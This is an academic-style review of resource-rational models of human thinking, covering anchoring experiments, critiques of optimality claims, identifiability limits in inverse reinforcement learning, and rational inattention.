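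The formula for the remaining bias does not contain M, so people who chose the best number of steps for each question would end up equally biased whether they started near the answer or far from it. But the account is meant to explain why people are more biased when the anchor is further away, so it must assume that they take about the same number of steps for all questions of a certain type. This assumption is reasonable, because someone who knew how far the anchor was from the answer would already know the answer.

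Lieder and colleagues first tested the model on an earlier study in which 54 people estimated six quantities, such as the freezing point of vodka and the length of Mars's orbit around the sun. With one adjustable number, the penalty for each step, the model's predicted adjustments correlated at 0.95 with the real ones. In a second data set, some people had to remember eight letters while they made their estimates. They adjusted less, and their estimated penalty per step was 0.31, compared with 0.18 without the memory task. Both results fit the account, but the correlation is based on only six averages, and Lieder and colleagues estimated the penalties from the same answers that the model was meant to explain.

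### What happens when time or errors cost more

A better test is to change the costs and see whether people adjust more or less. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, asked people online to predict when a passenger would catch a bus. Participants saw the timetable, ten past departures and the time when the passenger reached the stop. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error, and in others they lost points for both or for neither. The first experiment, with 24 participants after exclusions, gave them no anchor. In the second, 43 participants first said whether the passenger would leave before or after a given time. The researchers estimated what percentage of the distance from the starting point to the correct answer people covered:

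| What cost points | No anchor given | Anchor given |
|---|---|---|
| Neither time nor errors | 43.6 | 30.0 |
| Errors only | 57.8 | 44.4 |
| Time only | 19.6 | 24.5 |
| Both | 42.5 | 32.0 |

People adjusted most when only errors were heavily penalized and least when only time was. But any theory in which careful thought takes time would predict this ordering, including one in which people think far too little in all four conditions. Lieder and colleagues also point out that they used only two levels of each penalty. People may adjust their effort gradually, as the model requires, or switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating.

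The bus experiments also may not have measured anchoring. The departure times were partly random, so even the best possible predictions would have been too late when the bus was early and too early when it was late. The analysis counts these errors as insufficient adjustment. In the second experiment, the low anchor was 3 minutes after the first bus was due and the high anchor was 3 minutes after the second. If the buses ran 20 minutes apart, as in Lieder and colleagues' example, and people started from these anchors and covered less than a third of the distance to the answer, the average predictions from the two anchors would have been about 14 minutes apart. The actual difference was 2 minutes. The incentives did change how closely people's predictions followed the true departure times, but this supports the idea that people adjust their effort to the incentives more than the idea that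 they start at an anchor and stop early.

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, likewise say that the bus task differs too much from ordinary anchoring tasks for its effects to count clearly as anchoring. They ran four preregistered studies with 898 people in total and found no sign that time pressure increases anchoring. In the first, people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a number half or twice the true length. The anchors had a large effect, about as strong with a two-minute limit as without one.

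But that limit probably did not make people think less about each river. Those under pressure typically took 124 seconds and finished only 12 to 17 of the 30 rivers, while the others took 266 seconds and finished nearly all of them, so both groups spent around 9 seconds per river. The other three studies avoided this problem by limiting the time for each question, although in two of them the anchors had little or no reliable effect. The fourth study provides the strongest of the four results against the resource-rational account, because it used classic anchoring questions and found clear anchoring but no effect of time.

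Lieder and colleagues could reply that Röseler and colleagues did not pay participants for accuracy. Participants with little reason to be accurate might stop adjusting before the time limit, so the limit would make no difference. A direct test would use the classic questions, pay people for accurate answers and charge them for each second they take.

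## The view that many mistakes are not optimal in any sense

The participants in the anchoring studies may have had too little reason to be accurate, but sceptics point out that defenders of resource-rational analysis find such replies easily. If defenders can always protect the theory by proposing another demand on mental resources or a weaker incentive, then calling a mistake optimal tells us little about it.

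Some sceptics want psychologists to stop asking whether behavior is optimal. Rahnev and Denison (2018) reach this position in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* after reviewing errors in nearly every kind of perceptual task. They object to both "optimal" and "suboptimal" as verdicts because each depends on what the analyst assumes about people's goals and information. They would prefer a detailed model that predicts how people respond across many tasks, including their odd errors, even if it turns out to be a collection of unrelated tricks. They would add an explanation to the model only after it survived new experiments, and until then would consider it a "just-so story", a plausible but untested account of why some behavior makes sense.

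Other critics doubt that saving effort explains many errors. In a commentary on the article by Lieder and Griffiths, Davis and Marcus, a computer scientist and a psychologist, point out that parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords and that hundreds of people have died taking selfies. They add that ordinary people can remember far more after learning a few memory techniques, so the brain's capacity cannot be the only limit on what they remember.

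Lieder and Griffiths respond that a mental strategy can fail badly in some situations and still be the best on average. Human memory may also be better suited to problems our ancestors faced, such as finding the way home, than to remembering ten-digit numbers. They are right that a few disasters cannot refute a claim about averages. But to show that forgetting a ripcord results from a trade-off that makes memory good overall, someone would have to estimate what resources a more reliable memory would need.

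### Costs chosen after seeing the data

Rahnev, in his own commentary, says that for most experiments it is not too difficult to find assumptions that make behavior look close to rational. For example, people often give too little weight to probabilities an experimenter tells them. This may be because they misjudge the probabilities and then decide optimally, or because they judge them fairly well and decide badly. An analyst who is free to choose how people misjudge probabilities can always pick the first explanation.

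The sampling model shows how much freedom a single unknown cost allows. Suppose that a correct decision earns $1, a wrong one earns nothing, all odds are equally likely, and each imagined possibility has a fixed price. Each of these numbers of samples is then the best at some price:

| Samples drawn per decision | Prices at which this number is best |
|---|---|
| None | Above 16.7 cents |
| One | 1.7 to 16.7 cents |
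| Three | 0.7 to 1.7 cents |
| Five | 0.4 to 0.7 cents |

An analyst who sets the price after watching people decide can therefore call the hasty and the careful equally optimal.

Bates, Sims and Jacobs complain that researchers assume a different cost in each field, such as time for decisions, storage for memory and the number of variables for reasoning. They propose using one limit everywhere, which is how much information a person can carry from perception to action. Lewis and Howes, who support the resource-rational approach, also worry about the cost term. Mental effort, unlike lost time, needs its own term, and without a theory of how people experience effort, the analyst can set that term almost at will.

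Lieder and Griffiths agree that the field needs such a theory. They reject the single limit because a shortage of time is different from a shortage of memory. Their main answer is that limits are real properties of the brain, and that researchers should measure them separately or, where they can't, judge a model by findings it was not designed to explain. They admit that their models are hard to falsify in practice because limits are hard to measure.

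This is the right standard, but another of their answers makes it easier to evade. The psychologist Dimov argues that measuring mental limits has gone slowly because even the simplest behavior draws on most of the mind. He suggests assuming that people are optimal and working out which limits would make their behavior optimal, and Lieder and Griffiths agree that this can help. Researchers can infer limits this way, or use limits measured independently to test whether people are optimal, but they cannot do both with the same data.

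Limited resources don't seem to explain some kinds of mistakes. Mandelbaum, Won and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God read a fake news report claiming that newly found letters showed the New Testament's writers knew this to be false. Readers who believed the report came away with stronger faith. Someone short of time or memory might respond too little to evidence, but these readers moved in the opposite direction. Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers have already published rational models of such cases. But Mandelbaum and colleagues had already objected that such models assume people distrust the source, whereas these readers accepted it. An analyst could still call the response optimal by assuming that people value their faith enough to defend it against evidence. That may be true, but without separate evidence it is another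 assumption chosen after the fact to fit the behavior.

### The cost of deciding how to think

Working out how much to think also takes time. When each action takes 10 seconds, drawing one sample per decision earns $6.06 in 100 seconds, but only $5.56 if the person spends a second before each decision working out that one sample is best. Justifying that extra second would take more thought, which would also need justifying, and so on.

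Davis and Marcus say that a serious version of the theory must claim that people balance effort against accuracy optimally. They think honest readers will remember times when they were too impatient to avoid a large, foreseeable loss. Lieder and Griffiths answer that no one can meet this standard, because deciding how much to think itself takes thought, and so does deciding how much thought to give that decision, and so on. They say people instead decide how much to think by using simple rules that work well on average. Someone following such a rule will sometimes think too little and sometimes too much.

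This answer stops the regress, since a person with a good habit need not justify it on every occasion. But it also excuses every misjudgment of effort. Colombo, a philosopher, asks how far people may fall short of the best strategy before it counts as an error. Lieder and Griffiths propose modeling the rules for allocating thought as well, and using them to predict when people will decide hastily and when they will overthink. Until an analyst has specified those rules, a single hasty decision is not evidence either way.

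### Strategies that are too hard to find

A person who followed the laws of probability exactly would soon run out of capacity. In an example from Atmanspacher, Basieva and colleagues, each player in a game has three possible moves. Assigning a probability to every combination of moves would take 9 probabilities for two players and 59,049 for ten. Analysts face a similar problem. According to Rahnev, finding the truly rational strategy would require describing every environment a person has experienced and those that shaped their ancestors' brains.

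This is no obstacle for a person who already has a good simple rule, but Lieder and Griffiths largely concede that it is one for the analyst. They accept that their method could not prove people were resource-rational even if they were, and say that proving people rational was never the goal. They assume optimality to search more efficiently through the many mental processes that could produce a given behavior.

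That position is more modest than parts of their original article, where they called people's decision mechanisms "surprisingly resource-rational" and proposed to redefine a cognitive bias as a departure from resource rationality. Rahnev objects to this move from a research method to a claim about people. Narrower claims are still possible in a laboratory task with known rules and a limited set of strategies. A computer can find the best of those strategies, as it did for the bets with hidden payoffs. Researchers can then check whether people use it, although the answer applies only to that task and those strategies.

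### What evolution and learning can reach

If people do not search for the best strategy themselves, then evolution and learning have to find it, and several commentators doubt that they can. Haas and Klein note that evolution often produces traits that are merely good enough, and that what can evolve depends on what has already evolved. Ma and Woodford add that people can never be certain about their environment from limited experience. Learning may therefore never reach the best strategy, especially if the environment keeps changing. Persaud and colleagues imagine a child who searches narrowly because of a poor memory and keeps the habit after their memory has improved, when it no longer suits them.

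Lieder and Griffiths accept much of this, acknowledging that if many strategies do almost equally well, people need not end up with the best one. For example, when each action takes 60 seconds, drawing three samples earns only about 2 cents more per 100 seconds than drawing one. Someone who compared the two by their earnings would need more than 13,000 decisions of each kind, or about 470 hours, to tell the difference clearly from chance. Failing to learn this reduces earnings by less than 2 percent, but an analyst who assumed that the person had found the best strategy would overestimate the cost of thinking.

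The philosopher Schulz defends the theory by arguing that efficient thinking saves energy, which matters for survival. This is a reason to expect economical minds, though not optimal ones. Lieder and Griffiths also suggest treating abilities that appeared early in evolution as part of the mind's machinery, and asking only how well people use it. This is sensible for limits that biologists can identify independently. But if every inherited flaw counts as a limit, then whatever people do is the best they could have done, and the claim that they think optimally is empty, as Davis and Marcus warn.

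### Optimality as a working assumption

The main argument for keeping the assumption of optimality is that it produces good experiments. Stocker, in *Credo for optimality*, a commentary on Rahnev and Denison, agrees that the label "optimal" is of little use for comparing finished models but finds the idea invaluable for deriving them. Researchers can use it to make exact predictions before running an experiment, and then use the numbers fitted in one task to predict behavior in another. Calling behavior suboptimal only rejects a hypothesis, and Stocker sees no alternative that generates predictions as readily. He gives the example of perceptual biases that contradicted the usual optimal model. His laboratory added a limit on the brain's capacity to represent what it senses, which explained the biases and led to a new law relating a person's bias to how finely they can tell stimuli apart.

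Sceptics could call the added limit another attempt to save the claim that behavior is optimal. The new law is a good answer to them, because the researchers had not added the limit to explain that law. Stocker is less convincing when he says that optimality follows directly from the theory of evolution, since natural selection can favor the better of two designs without producing the best possible one.

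Lewis and Howes defend a procedure they first proposed in 2009. The researcher first specifies the mental machinery, the strategies it could run, and what counts as success, then works out which strategies are best before looking at the data. The researcher therefore can't choose a strategy because it fits the data, but can still go back and change the machinery.

Rahnev and Denison reply to such arguments that people can come close to optimal results by following suboptimal rules, so a model should be judged only by how well it describes what people do. But Rahnev also sees a use for resource-rational analysis. Almost anyone asked to run 1,000 meters will jog rather than sprint, though probably not at the best possible pace, and a researcher who measured how quickly their muscles tire would understand their running better. On this view, the optimal pace is a useful first approximation even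 for a runner who never finds it. It will be a poor approximation if the researcher has misunderstood the runner's goal, for instance if the runner wants to enjoy the scenery.

### Whether noise is a fault

People are often inconsistent as well as wrong. When they choose twice between the same two gambles of similar expected value, they reverse their choice about a quarter of the time. Most models treat this as random error added to an otherwise orderly decision. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Noise in Cognition* (2025) that the inconsistency may instead come from a useful way of thinking. They propose that people explore possibilities by taking random steps from one to the next, as in the resource-rational model of anchoring. Without the randomness, people would miss alternatives worth considering.

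Careless responding cannot account for all of the inconsistency. A gamble with a 15 percent chance of £30 and a 10 percent chance of £10 is plainly better than one with a 10 percent chance of £30 and a 15 percent chance of £10, and in two studies of such choices people were inconsistent only about 2 and 5 percent of the time. Accidental key presses would be just as rare when the gambles were close in value. Sanborn and colleagues also report that errors in successive judgments are related and that unusually large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. A search that mostly takes small steps and sometimes jumps would produce both patterns.

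This is good evidence that much of the randomness arises while people are thinking, but weaker evidence that the randomness helps them. Sanborn and colleagues acknowledge that a design flaw could have the same structure. They cite research in which this kind of noise was useful when rewards changed unpredictably, a situation where exploring should help. Someone choosing between two fully described gambles has much less to discover. Reversing that choice may be only a side effect of a habit that is useful elsewhere, in which case a sceptic could still fairly call it a mistake.

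### What would count against a resource-rational claim

A resource-rational claim becomes testable when a researcher measures a cost in one task and keeps it fixed in another. Suppose a person draws one sample per decision at stakes of $1. The cost of a sample must then be between 1.7 and 16.7 cents. If that cost stays the same when the stakes rise to $10, the person should draw between 3 and 11 samples. Still drawing only one would contradict the claim. The researcher could reply that the person is unable to draw more than one, but that explanation would fail if the person drew three in a similar task.

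Measuring the price separately would allow a sharper test, because the analyst would have to predict an exact number of samples for the $10 decision with nothing left to adjust. Rahnev demands this kind of test before anyone claims that people are rational, and says that very few papers contain one.

Even this test depends on imagining an outcome taking the same effort in both tasks. Imagining traffic on a familiar road may be easier than imagining the payoffs of an unfamiliar bet, and that difference alone might explain a wrong prediction. Researchers therefore need to say in advance which tasks should take the same effort, and why. If they decide this after a prediction has failed, they are again adjusting the assumed effort to fit the data.

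## Does adding thinking costs make values harder to infer?

If an analyst can choose after the fact how tiring a decision was, they can often make the decision fit different assumptions about what the person wanted. But values can be ambiguous even when thinking takes no effort, because the behavior of an agent that never makes mistakes can still fit more than one set of rewards.

### Ambiguity without mistakes

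Part of this doubt is only about units. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four places behaves in every environment exactly like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number changes no choices. An agent that cares about nothing could also behave in any way, so indifference is always a possible explanation.

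The rest of the doubt comes from limited observation. A mouse that has never had to choose between cheese and fruit has not shown which it prefers. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could freely redesign the mouse's environment could remove this part of the doubt with only a small number of environments.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit an agent that usually, but not always, takes the better action. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, λ the amount of randomness in its choices, γ the weight it gives to the next step compared with the present one, and T(s′ | s, a) the chance that the action leads to state s′. The agent's behavior then fits the reward function

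f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v(s) is the total value of being in state s, and the analyst can choose these values freely. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 20 independent probabilities, because the three in each state add up to 1, so 10 numbers remain free. They remain free because an action can be attractive in itself or for what it leads to. Someone who walks to a café every morning may enjoy the walk or the coffee.

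Researchers can identify the rewards by also observing a second agent with the same rewards but different patience, or the same agent in a sufficiently different environment. In the example, equating the two sets of rewards gives 30 equations for 20 unknown state values, which is usually enough to determine the rewards up to a constant. But if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

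The proof requires the analyst to know λ. It can be read as a thinking cost because the agent earns a bonus for choosing at random and loses some of it by choosing more precisely. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 73 percent of the time. If λ is 1, tea must be worth 1 more than coffee to them, and if λ is 5, it must be worth 5 more. Multiplying both λ and all of a person's rewards by five leaves their choices the same in every environment. An analyst who knows only that λ stays the same can still learn how all the rewards compare with each other, but not how they compare with the effort of choosing carefully. A thinking cost with a single unknown number therefore adds little ambiguity.

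### Any values can fit any behavior

These results assume that the analyst knows how the agent turns its rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption and treat the planner as a function p that turns a reward function R into a policy. A planner-reward pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

They then prove that for every reward function R and every policy π, some planner p maps R to π. One such planner ignores R and always produces π. Knowing exactly what a person would do in every situation therefore doesn't, by itself, rule out any reward function.

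Three pairs show how absurd a fitting explanation can be. Take a woman who drinks tea at breakfast and wine at dinner.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and always produces her policy | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and drinks out of mechanical habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always gets exactly what she wants, even when she spills the wine |
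| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always chooses the worst option |

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. More sensible pairs have a problem too. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. If (p, R) fits the person's behavior, (−p, −R) fits it equally well, although −R reverses everything the person values.

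This would matter a great deal to anyone acting on the inferred values. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function would make the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss, and behavior alone cannot rule out that reward function.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it down. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few extra instructions, such as "ignore the rewards" or "give 1 for whatever the policy does", are enough to turn a program for the policy into any of the three degenerate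 pairs. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting explanation can be. Simplicity also cannot distinguish a reward function from its opposite, because reversing a person's values takes only two minus signs.

A realistic explanation is probably longer. It would have to include how strongly anchoring affects the person, and why it affects the price they will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture, supported by the long failure to find a simple theory of human irrationality. A program's length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that gives the true explanation the shortest code, but only if they already knew that explanation. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

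If the analyst allows every possible planner, adding thinking costs cannot make values harder to infer. Every reward function already fits the observed behavior when paired with some planner, and the allowed planners already include those that save effort.

People nevertheless judge each other's values all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how rational others are, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from behavior alone. In one of their examples, Alice holds a full house in a poker game against Bob. Bob can beat her only if he has a pair of tens, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, from the odds, that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his manner that he has the tens. The two explanations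 give her opposite values and beliefs. An observer who knew whether she was calculating odds or reading Bob's manner could tell which explanation was right, but would need to know what each step in her thinking was about.

### How much freedom a cost adds

Most analysts allow far fewer planners. For example, they might assume that a person maximizes the reward they expect, given their beliefs, minus the cost of thinking. How much harder an unknown thinking cost makes it to infer the person's values then depends on what else is unknown.

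Suppose someone will pay at most £6 for a board game with complicated rules. The formula from the shop example applies, so q × v − c = 6, where v is what the game is worth to them if they find people to play with, q is the probability they assign to finding them, and c is the effort of learning the rules, measured in pounds. Suppose also that q is between 0.5 and 1, and c is between £0 and £4.

| What the analyst assumes | Possible values of the game |
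|---|---|
| Certain to find players, no effort | £6 |
| Unknown belief, no effort | £6 to £12 |
| Unknown belief, unknown effort | £6 to £20 |
| Unknown belief, effort measured at £4 | £10 to £20 |
| Belief measured at 0.8, effort at £4 | £12.50 |

Adding the unknown effort increases the width of the range from £6 to £14. It can never narrow the range, because the model without effort is the special case in which c is zero, so every explanation that fitted before still fits. Measuring the effort reduces the width to £10. This is still wider than the range from the model without effort, but if the measurements in the last row are right, that model's range leaves out the true value.

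If the cost can be anything, a person's behavior is consistent with any rewards, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the action a person takes costs nothing, and every other action costs 3. After subtracting the cost, the chosen action is worth at least −1 and the others at most −2, so the person is making the best possible choice whatever their rewards are.

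Unlimited beliefs already cause nearly the same trouble, as the complete class theorems suggest, so an unlimited cost adds little to them.

### Resource rationality as a source of assumptions

Resource-rational analysis could supply some of the missing limits. It rules out one degenerate pair, because a person who makes good use of limited computation would not consistently seek the worst outcome. It also makes the pair with no values testable if researchers have measured how much thought each action takes, since a person who wanted nothing would do whatever took the least thought. But excluding the explanation in which the woman wanted to do everything she did, including spilling the wine, also requires assumptions about what people are likely to value.

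Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this could work in practice. Their doubt is less convincing for laboratory tasks with known rules, but those tasks rarely involve the values that matter most to people.

They also question whose goals the mind serves. If evolution shaped people's mental shortcuts, those shortcuts should favor survival and reproduction, which are not the same as what people want. For example, a strong appetite for sugar was useful when food was scarce. An analyst who assumed that this appetite efficiently served a dieter's own goals would conclude that the dieter wanted the sugar. The objection is weaker for strategies that people learn to reach goals they chose, such as a student's exam technique. Lieder and Griffiths's formulas also use what the person values as the standard, not reproductive success. But the analyst is trying to infer those values, so the formulas cannot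 supply them.

### Fixing some parts and inferring the rest

Analysts can avoid some of the ambiguity by deciding in advance which parts of an explanation to infer. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, divide the parts into those the analyst imposes as a standard and those the analyst learns from behavior. In their most detailed example, an agent maximizes

expected reward − α × I₁ − β × I₂ − η × I₃

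Each I term measures how much information the agent uses to depart from a default. The default is its usual way of acting for I₁, its usual assumptions about the environment for I₂, and its usual way of updating beliefs for I₃. The weights α, β and η set how heavily each departure is penalized. An agent with a high α, for instance, will mostly act out of habit even when its beliefs are accurate.

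A researcher studying doctors could take the reward from medical guidelines and then estimate the three cost parameters. The result would describe each doctor relative to the guidelines. If a doctor ordered fewer tests to spare patients worry, the researcher might mistake this for a high cost of departing from habit. Jarrett and colleagues intend their method to describe imperfect behavior, and it does that well. It can show what a doctor wants only if the researcher's assumptions, such as the reward, are correct.

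### Limits that make values clearer

If the analyst knows a person's limits, mistakes can reveal more about the person's values than perfect choices would. A perfectly rational person who prefers tea to coffee always chooses tea, whether the difference in value is 1 or 3. With the noise described earlier and λ at 1, they would choose tea 73 percent of the time if the difference is 1 and 95 percent if it is 3, so the frequency of mistakes shows the strength of the preference. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that in some environments noisy behavior completely identifies the right reward function among many, even though rational behavior reveals nothing about which one is right.

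They also simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever their reward function. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake the car in front if they cared most about speed. An analyst who knew how far ahead the drivers planned got about half of the information needed to identify their reward function from three-step drivers, 41 percent from five-step drivers, and less than 1 percent from seven-step drivers.

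In small random environments, seven of the eight biases that Chan and colleagues tried made rewards easier to infer at some strength. They compared each bias at its best strength, but real people's biases may be weaker or stronger. They also used simulated people. They explain that a test on real people would need an independent measure of what those people want, and that an experimenter who misunderstood the people's biases could get this measure wrong too.

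Knowing a person's limits does not always help us infer their values. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies agents whose preferences change as rewards come closer. In one example, an agent can join a gym for a reward of −1, then exercise for a reward of −16, and then receive a benefit of 30. It divides a reward one step away by 2 and a reward two steps away by 3. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent joins. Once it has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it goes home without exercising.

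Skalse and Abate prove that observing such agents, for however long, is not generally enough to work out the best policy for them. This is worse than the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues describe, because all the rewards that fit their agent imply the same best policy in the environment where the analyst observed it. Skalse and Abate also count planning a fixed number of steps ahead as a form of discounting. For example, a walker who considers only the next step shows at each junction which path they like better, but never whether they would rather be at the harbor or in the park. Adding 10 to the reward of every path at the harbor would not change any of the walker's choices, although it might determine where a more far-sighted person would go.

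Short-sighted drivers can be so informative in Chan and colleagues' simulation because the analyst considers only four candidate reward functions. When a driver leaves the road to overtake, the analyst learns how much that driver cares about speed everywhere. The walker's rewards can differ from place to place without any pattern, so the analyst learns nothing about the harbor from choices in the park. Whether knowing a person's limits helps the analyst infer their values therefore depends on how much the analyst already assumes about those values.

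### What happens when the analyst gets the limits wrong

Inferring someone's values while ignoring their thinking costs can rule out the values they actually hold. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, describe a captain who can sail to port A, worth 10, port B, worth 5, or port C, worth 1. Hitting dangerous water carries a penalty of 100. The ship goes exactly where the captain steers it, but the captain is under mental strain and might make a mistake. Departing from an easy, habitual way of steering also takes effort. The captain therefore avoids the direct route to A and takes a route to B that leaves more room for error.

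This can be sensible. If B is safe, it is the better choice when the chance of hitting dangerous water on the way to A exceeds 5/110, or about 4.5 percent. But an analyst who assumes the captain plans perfectly and without effort will reject the captain's real rewards, because under those rewards a perfect captain would sail to A. More observations of the same behavior cannot correct this mistake. Allowing for random errors would not be enough either if the analyst assumed that the captain did not expect to make them when planning.

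Çelikok and colleagues propose a wider set of candidate rewards and prove that it contains every reward function that could explain such behavior, including the true one. In this set, the reward for an action can depend on the captain's whole pattern of behavior, so it can include the cost of departing from habit. Even a small environment then has infinitely many candidates, so the analyst has to rely more on assumptions, restricting the set by choosing a mathematical form for the rewards.

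A wrong model can also lead a helper to do harm. Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, models a dieter whose choices combine a fast, automatic response with slower deliberation. The automatic response assigns a value of 1 to a donut and 0 to a kale smoothie, while deliberation assigns −1 to the donut and 1 to the smoothie. Overriding the automatic response has a mental cost of ψ, which reduces the smoothie's value to 1 − ψ, so the dieter chooses it only if ψ is at most 2.

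The automatic response discounts the future more heavily, so overriding it is easier when choosing in advance. In the simulations, ψ is 5, and each step of delay multiplies rewards by 0.6 for the automatic response and 0.99 for deliberation. With these numbers, the dieter would choose a donut when eating now or one step from now, but a smoothie when eating two steps from now.

Peysakhovich placed this dieter on a grid with a donut and a smoothie and simulated 50 walks from each possible starting square. A standard method that assumed rational planning indicated that the dieter liked donuts, because the dieter ate the donut when starting close to it. A helper relying on this result would offer a donut when the dieter would, on reflection, prefer nothing. A method based on the correct model showed that only the dieter's automatic response favored donuts.

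Even with the right general theory, the method could fail if the analyst chose the wrong version of the model. The two versions differ in whether the automatic response takes into account that deliberation will also influence later choices. When Peysakhovich fitted the version without this foresight to a dieter who had it, the method went wrong in the same way as the rational model. The opposite mistake still gave the right order of preferences. The method also assumes that the dieter's true values are the deliberate ones. Many people would agree, but Armstrong and Mindermann say an analyst cannot learn this from behavior.

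Chan and colleagues tested a wider range of wrong models. When they treated simulated people with systematic biases as if their errors were random, the inferred rewards could be worse than the analyst's initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person might go to a small reward nearby because they never considered a larger one further away, and the analyst would conclude that the larger reward was worth little more to them. Getting the type of bias right but its strength wrong was often much better than assuming random errors. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness did less damage than that assumption. This is encouraging for resource-rational analysis, which is more likely to identify the kind of limit people have than its exact size. But each simulated person had only one bias, unlike real people, who have several at once.

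### Learning from several imperfect people

Another approach is to limit how large people's mistakes can be without explaining why they make them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that the analyst knows an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible result. The analyst keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit. Adding more people can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that this can lead to the right rewards even if nobody behaves close to optimally, provided that the people's combined behavior covers enough situations.

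They tested the method on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated person knew about only one. They measured error as how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred rewards. The error fell from 0.389 with one person to 0.043 with 20. A standard method that treats people as noisily rational barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gave high rewards to common actions even when they were mistakes.

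A second test used a small language model and five simulated demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. The inferred scores were higher for a fully correct answer than for a nearly correct one in 64 percent of comparisons with one demonstrator and 75 percent with all five. The standard method averaged 32 percent, which is worse than guessing. In the grid test, however, the standard method used the same fixed noise level for everyone. A 2025 method by Beliaev and Pedarsani, which Kim and colleagues cite, estimates each demonstrator's expertise from the data and might have done better.

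The simulated people on the grid made mistakes because they did not know about most of the shortcuts. The same method would apply if they had known about the shortcuts but found them too tiring to work out, since it uses only the size of the loss. But the analyst has to know the limit on that loss. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true rewards, while one that is too loose excludes very little, and at the loosest setting every reward function fits. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the results hold up. This is hard to do with real people, because measuring how much someone lost by a mistake requires knowing what they value.

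## Recovering preferences and attention costs from choices

Economists often model thinking as a choice to spend time or effort on information. In the theory of rational inattention, which builds on work by Christopher Sims, a person who is unsure what the options are worth decides how much to find out, then takes the option that looks best. An analyst who sees only the final choice can't tell someone who cares little about the outcome from someone who cares a great deal but finds the information hard to get. To separate them, the analyst has to see what happens when the payoff changes or the information becomes easier or harder to get.

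### Paying for information

The person begins by choosing a signal, which can be anything that bears on the true state of the world, such as the impression they get from skimming an insurance contract. A careful reading gives impressions that match the facts more often, but it costs more. Economists usually measure how informative a signal is by its mutual information with the state:

I = H(before the signal) − average H(after the signal), where H = −Σ p ln p

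H is Shannon entropy, which measures the uncertainty of someone who assigns the probabilities p. The person chooses the signal that maximizes expected payoff − λ × I, where λ is the unit cost of information.

Say a person faces two equally likely states and earns b for naming the right one and nothing otherwise. Their uncertainty starts at ln 2, or 0.69. A signal that makes them right 75 percent of the time lowers it to 0.56, so they gain 0.13 units of information. Being right 90 percent of the time takes 0.37 units. The attention cost of going from 75 to 90 percent is therefore almost twice that of going from guessing to 75 percent.

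In 2015 the economists Matějka and McKay worked out how such a person chooses. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, give the result in this form:

P(j | v) = P⁰ⱼ exp(vⱼ/λ) / Σₖ P⁰ₖ exp(vₖ/λ)

Here vⱼ is the actual value of option j, and P⁰ⱼ is the probability of choosing j averaged over all the states the person considers possible. Without these averages, the formula would be the ordinary model of noisy choice. They weight the choice toward options that looked good before the person learned anything, and an option that looked bad enough can have a weight of zero, so the person never chooses it. If learning takes very little effort, the person nearly always takes the best option, and if it takes too much, they learn nothing and take the option with the highest expected payoff.

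### What a bonus reveals

In the two-state example neither answer looks better in advance, so both weights are 1/2 and the formula reduces to

accuracy = exp(b/λ) / (exp(b/λ) + 1)

An accuracy of 75 percent means odds of 3 to 1, so b/λ = ln 3, or about 1.10. As with the choice between tea and coffee, this determines only the ratio of payoff to attention cost, and more observations of the same task would only make the estimate of that ratio more precise.

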